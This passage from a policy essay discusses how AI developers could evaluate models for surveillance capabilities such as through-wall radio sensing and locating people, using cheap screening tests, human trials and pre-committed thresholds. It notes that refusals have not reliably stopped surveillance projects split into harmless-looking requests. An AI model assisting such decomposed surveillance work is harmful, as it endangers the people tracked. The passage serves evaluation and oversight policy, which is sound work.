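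Neither company applies this method to surveillance, though it could be used there. It suits radio sensing because the cheap tests are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. OpenAI says some of its own tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't show that it has. If an agent passed the cheap tests, evaluators would still need a trial with people to find out whether it helped beginners.

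Suppose 10 of the next 200 models would give beginners a lot of help with sensing. A cheap test flags nine of them, along with a fifth of the harmless models, or 38. Developers would then run 47 full trials instead of 200 and miss one dangerous model. Both error rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for sensing. Developers should set a low threshold for flagging models, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary trial.

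The most useful indicator would be how accurately an agent detects people in unfamiliar rooms, compared with the best conventional method. Developers could add the tests on photographs and anonymous accounts described earlier. Anthropic has begun similar work outside its scaling policy, with new tests designed for military targeting that include locating people from fragments of information. It reports that models are steadily improving at such simulated tasks. Reports of misuse are another indicator, and a confirmed case of someone using a coding agent to sense people through a wall would justify a full trial even if the test scores hadn't changed.

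The warning signs for bulk analysis of posts and phone records have arguably appeared already. The misuse is documented, it involves models below Anthropic's top tier, and refusals haven't reliably stopped it, so another early warning would add little. It would be more useful for developers to measure and publish how often their safeguards stop a surveillance project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests.

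Someone also has to commit in advance to act on the indicators. A developer that chooses its own alert level after seeing the scores can always set it just above what its model scored. A government institute could set the level beforehand and run the same tests on every company's models. It would also need access to the companies' misuse reports, because a group that plans with one model and carries out the work with another may look harmless to both developers.
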